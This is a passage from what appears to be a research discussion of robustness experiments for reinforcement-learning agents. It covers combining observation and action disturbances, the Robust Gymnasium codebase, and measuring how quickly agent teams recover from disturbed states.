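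Experiments also need to combine disturbances. Agrawal and colleagues' agents coped well with strong noise in either their observations or their actions, but usually failed when they faced both. Three kinds of disturbance, each present or absent, give eight conditions, and testing one kind at a time covers only four, including the undisturbed case. Gu and colleagues' Robust Gymnasium has separate disruptors, which make such combinations easier to set up. Li and colleagues describe it as a codebase for both single-agent and multi-agent systems.

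To compare how quickly teams recover, an experiment should start them all from the same disturbed states, with their memory intact, and measure how long each takes to return to its normal reward per step. A second test can start each team from the states that its own behaviour under attack produced, because a team that let 40 cars pile up also has to clear them.
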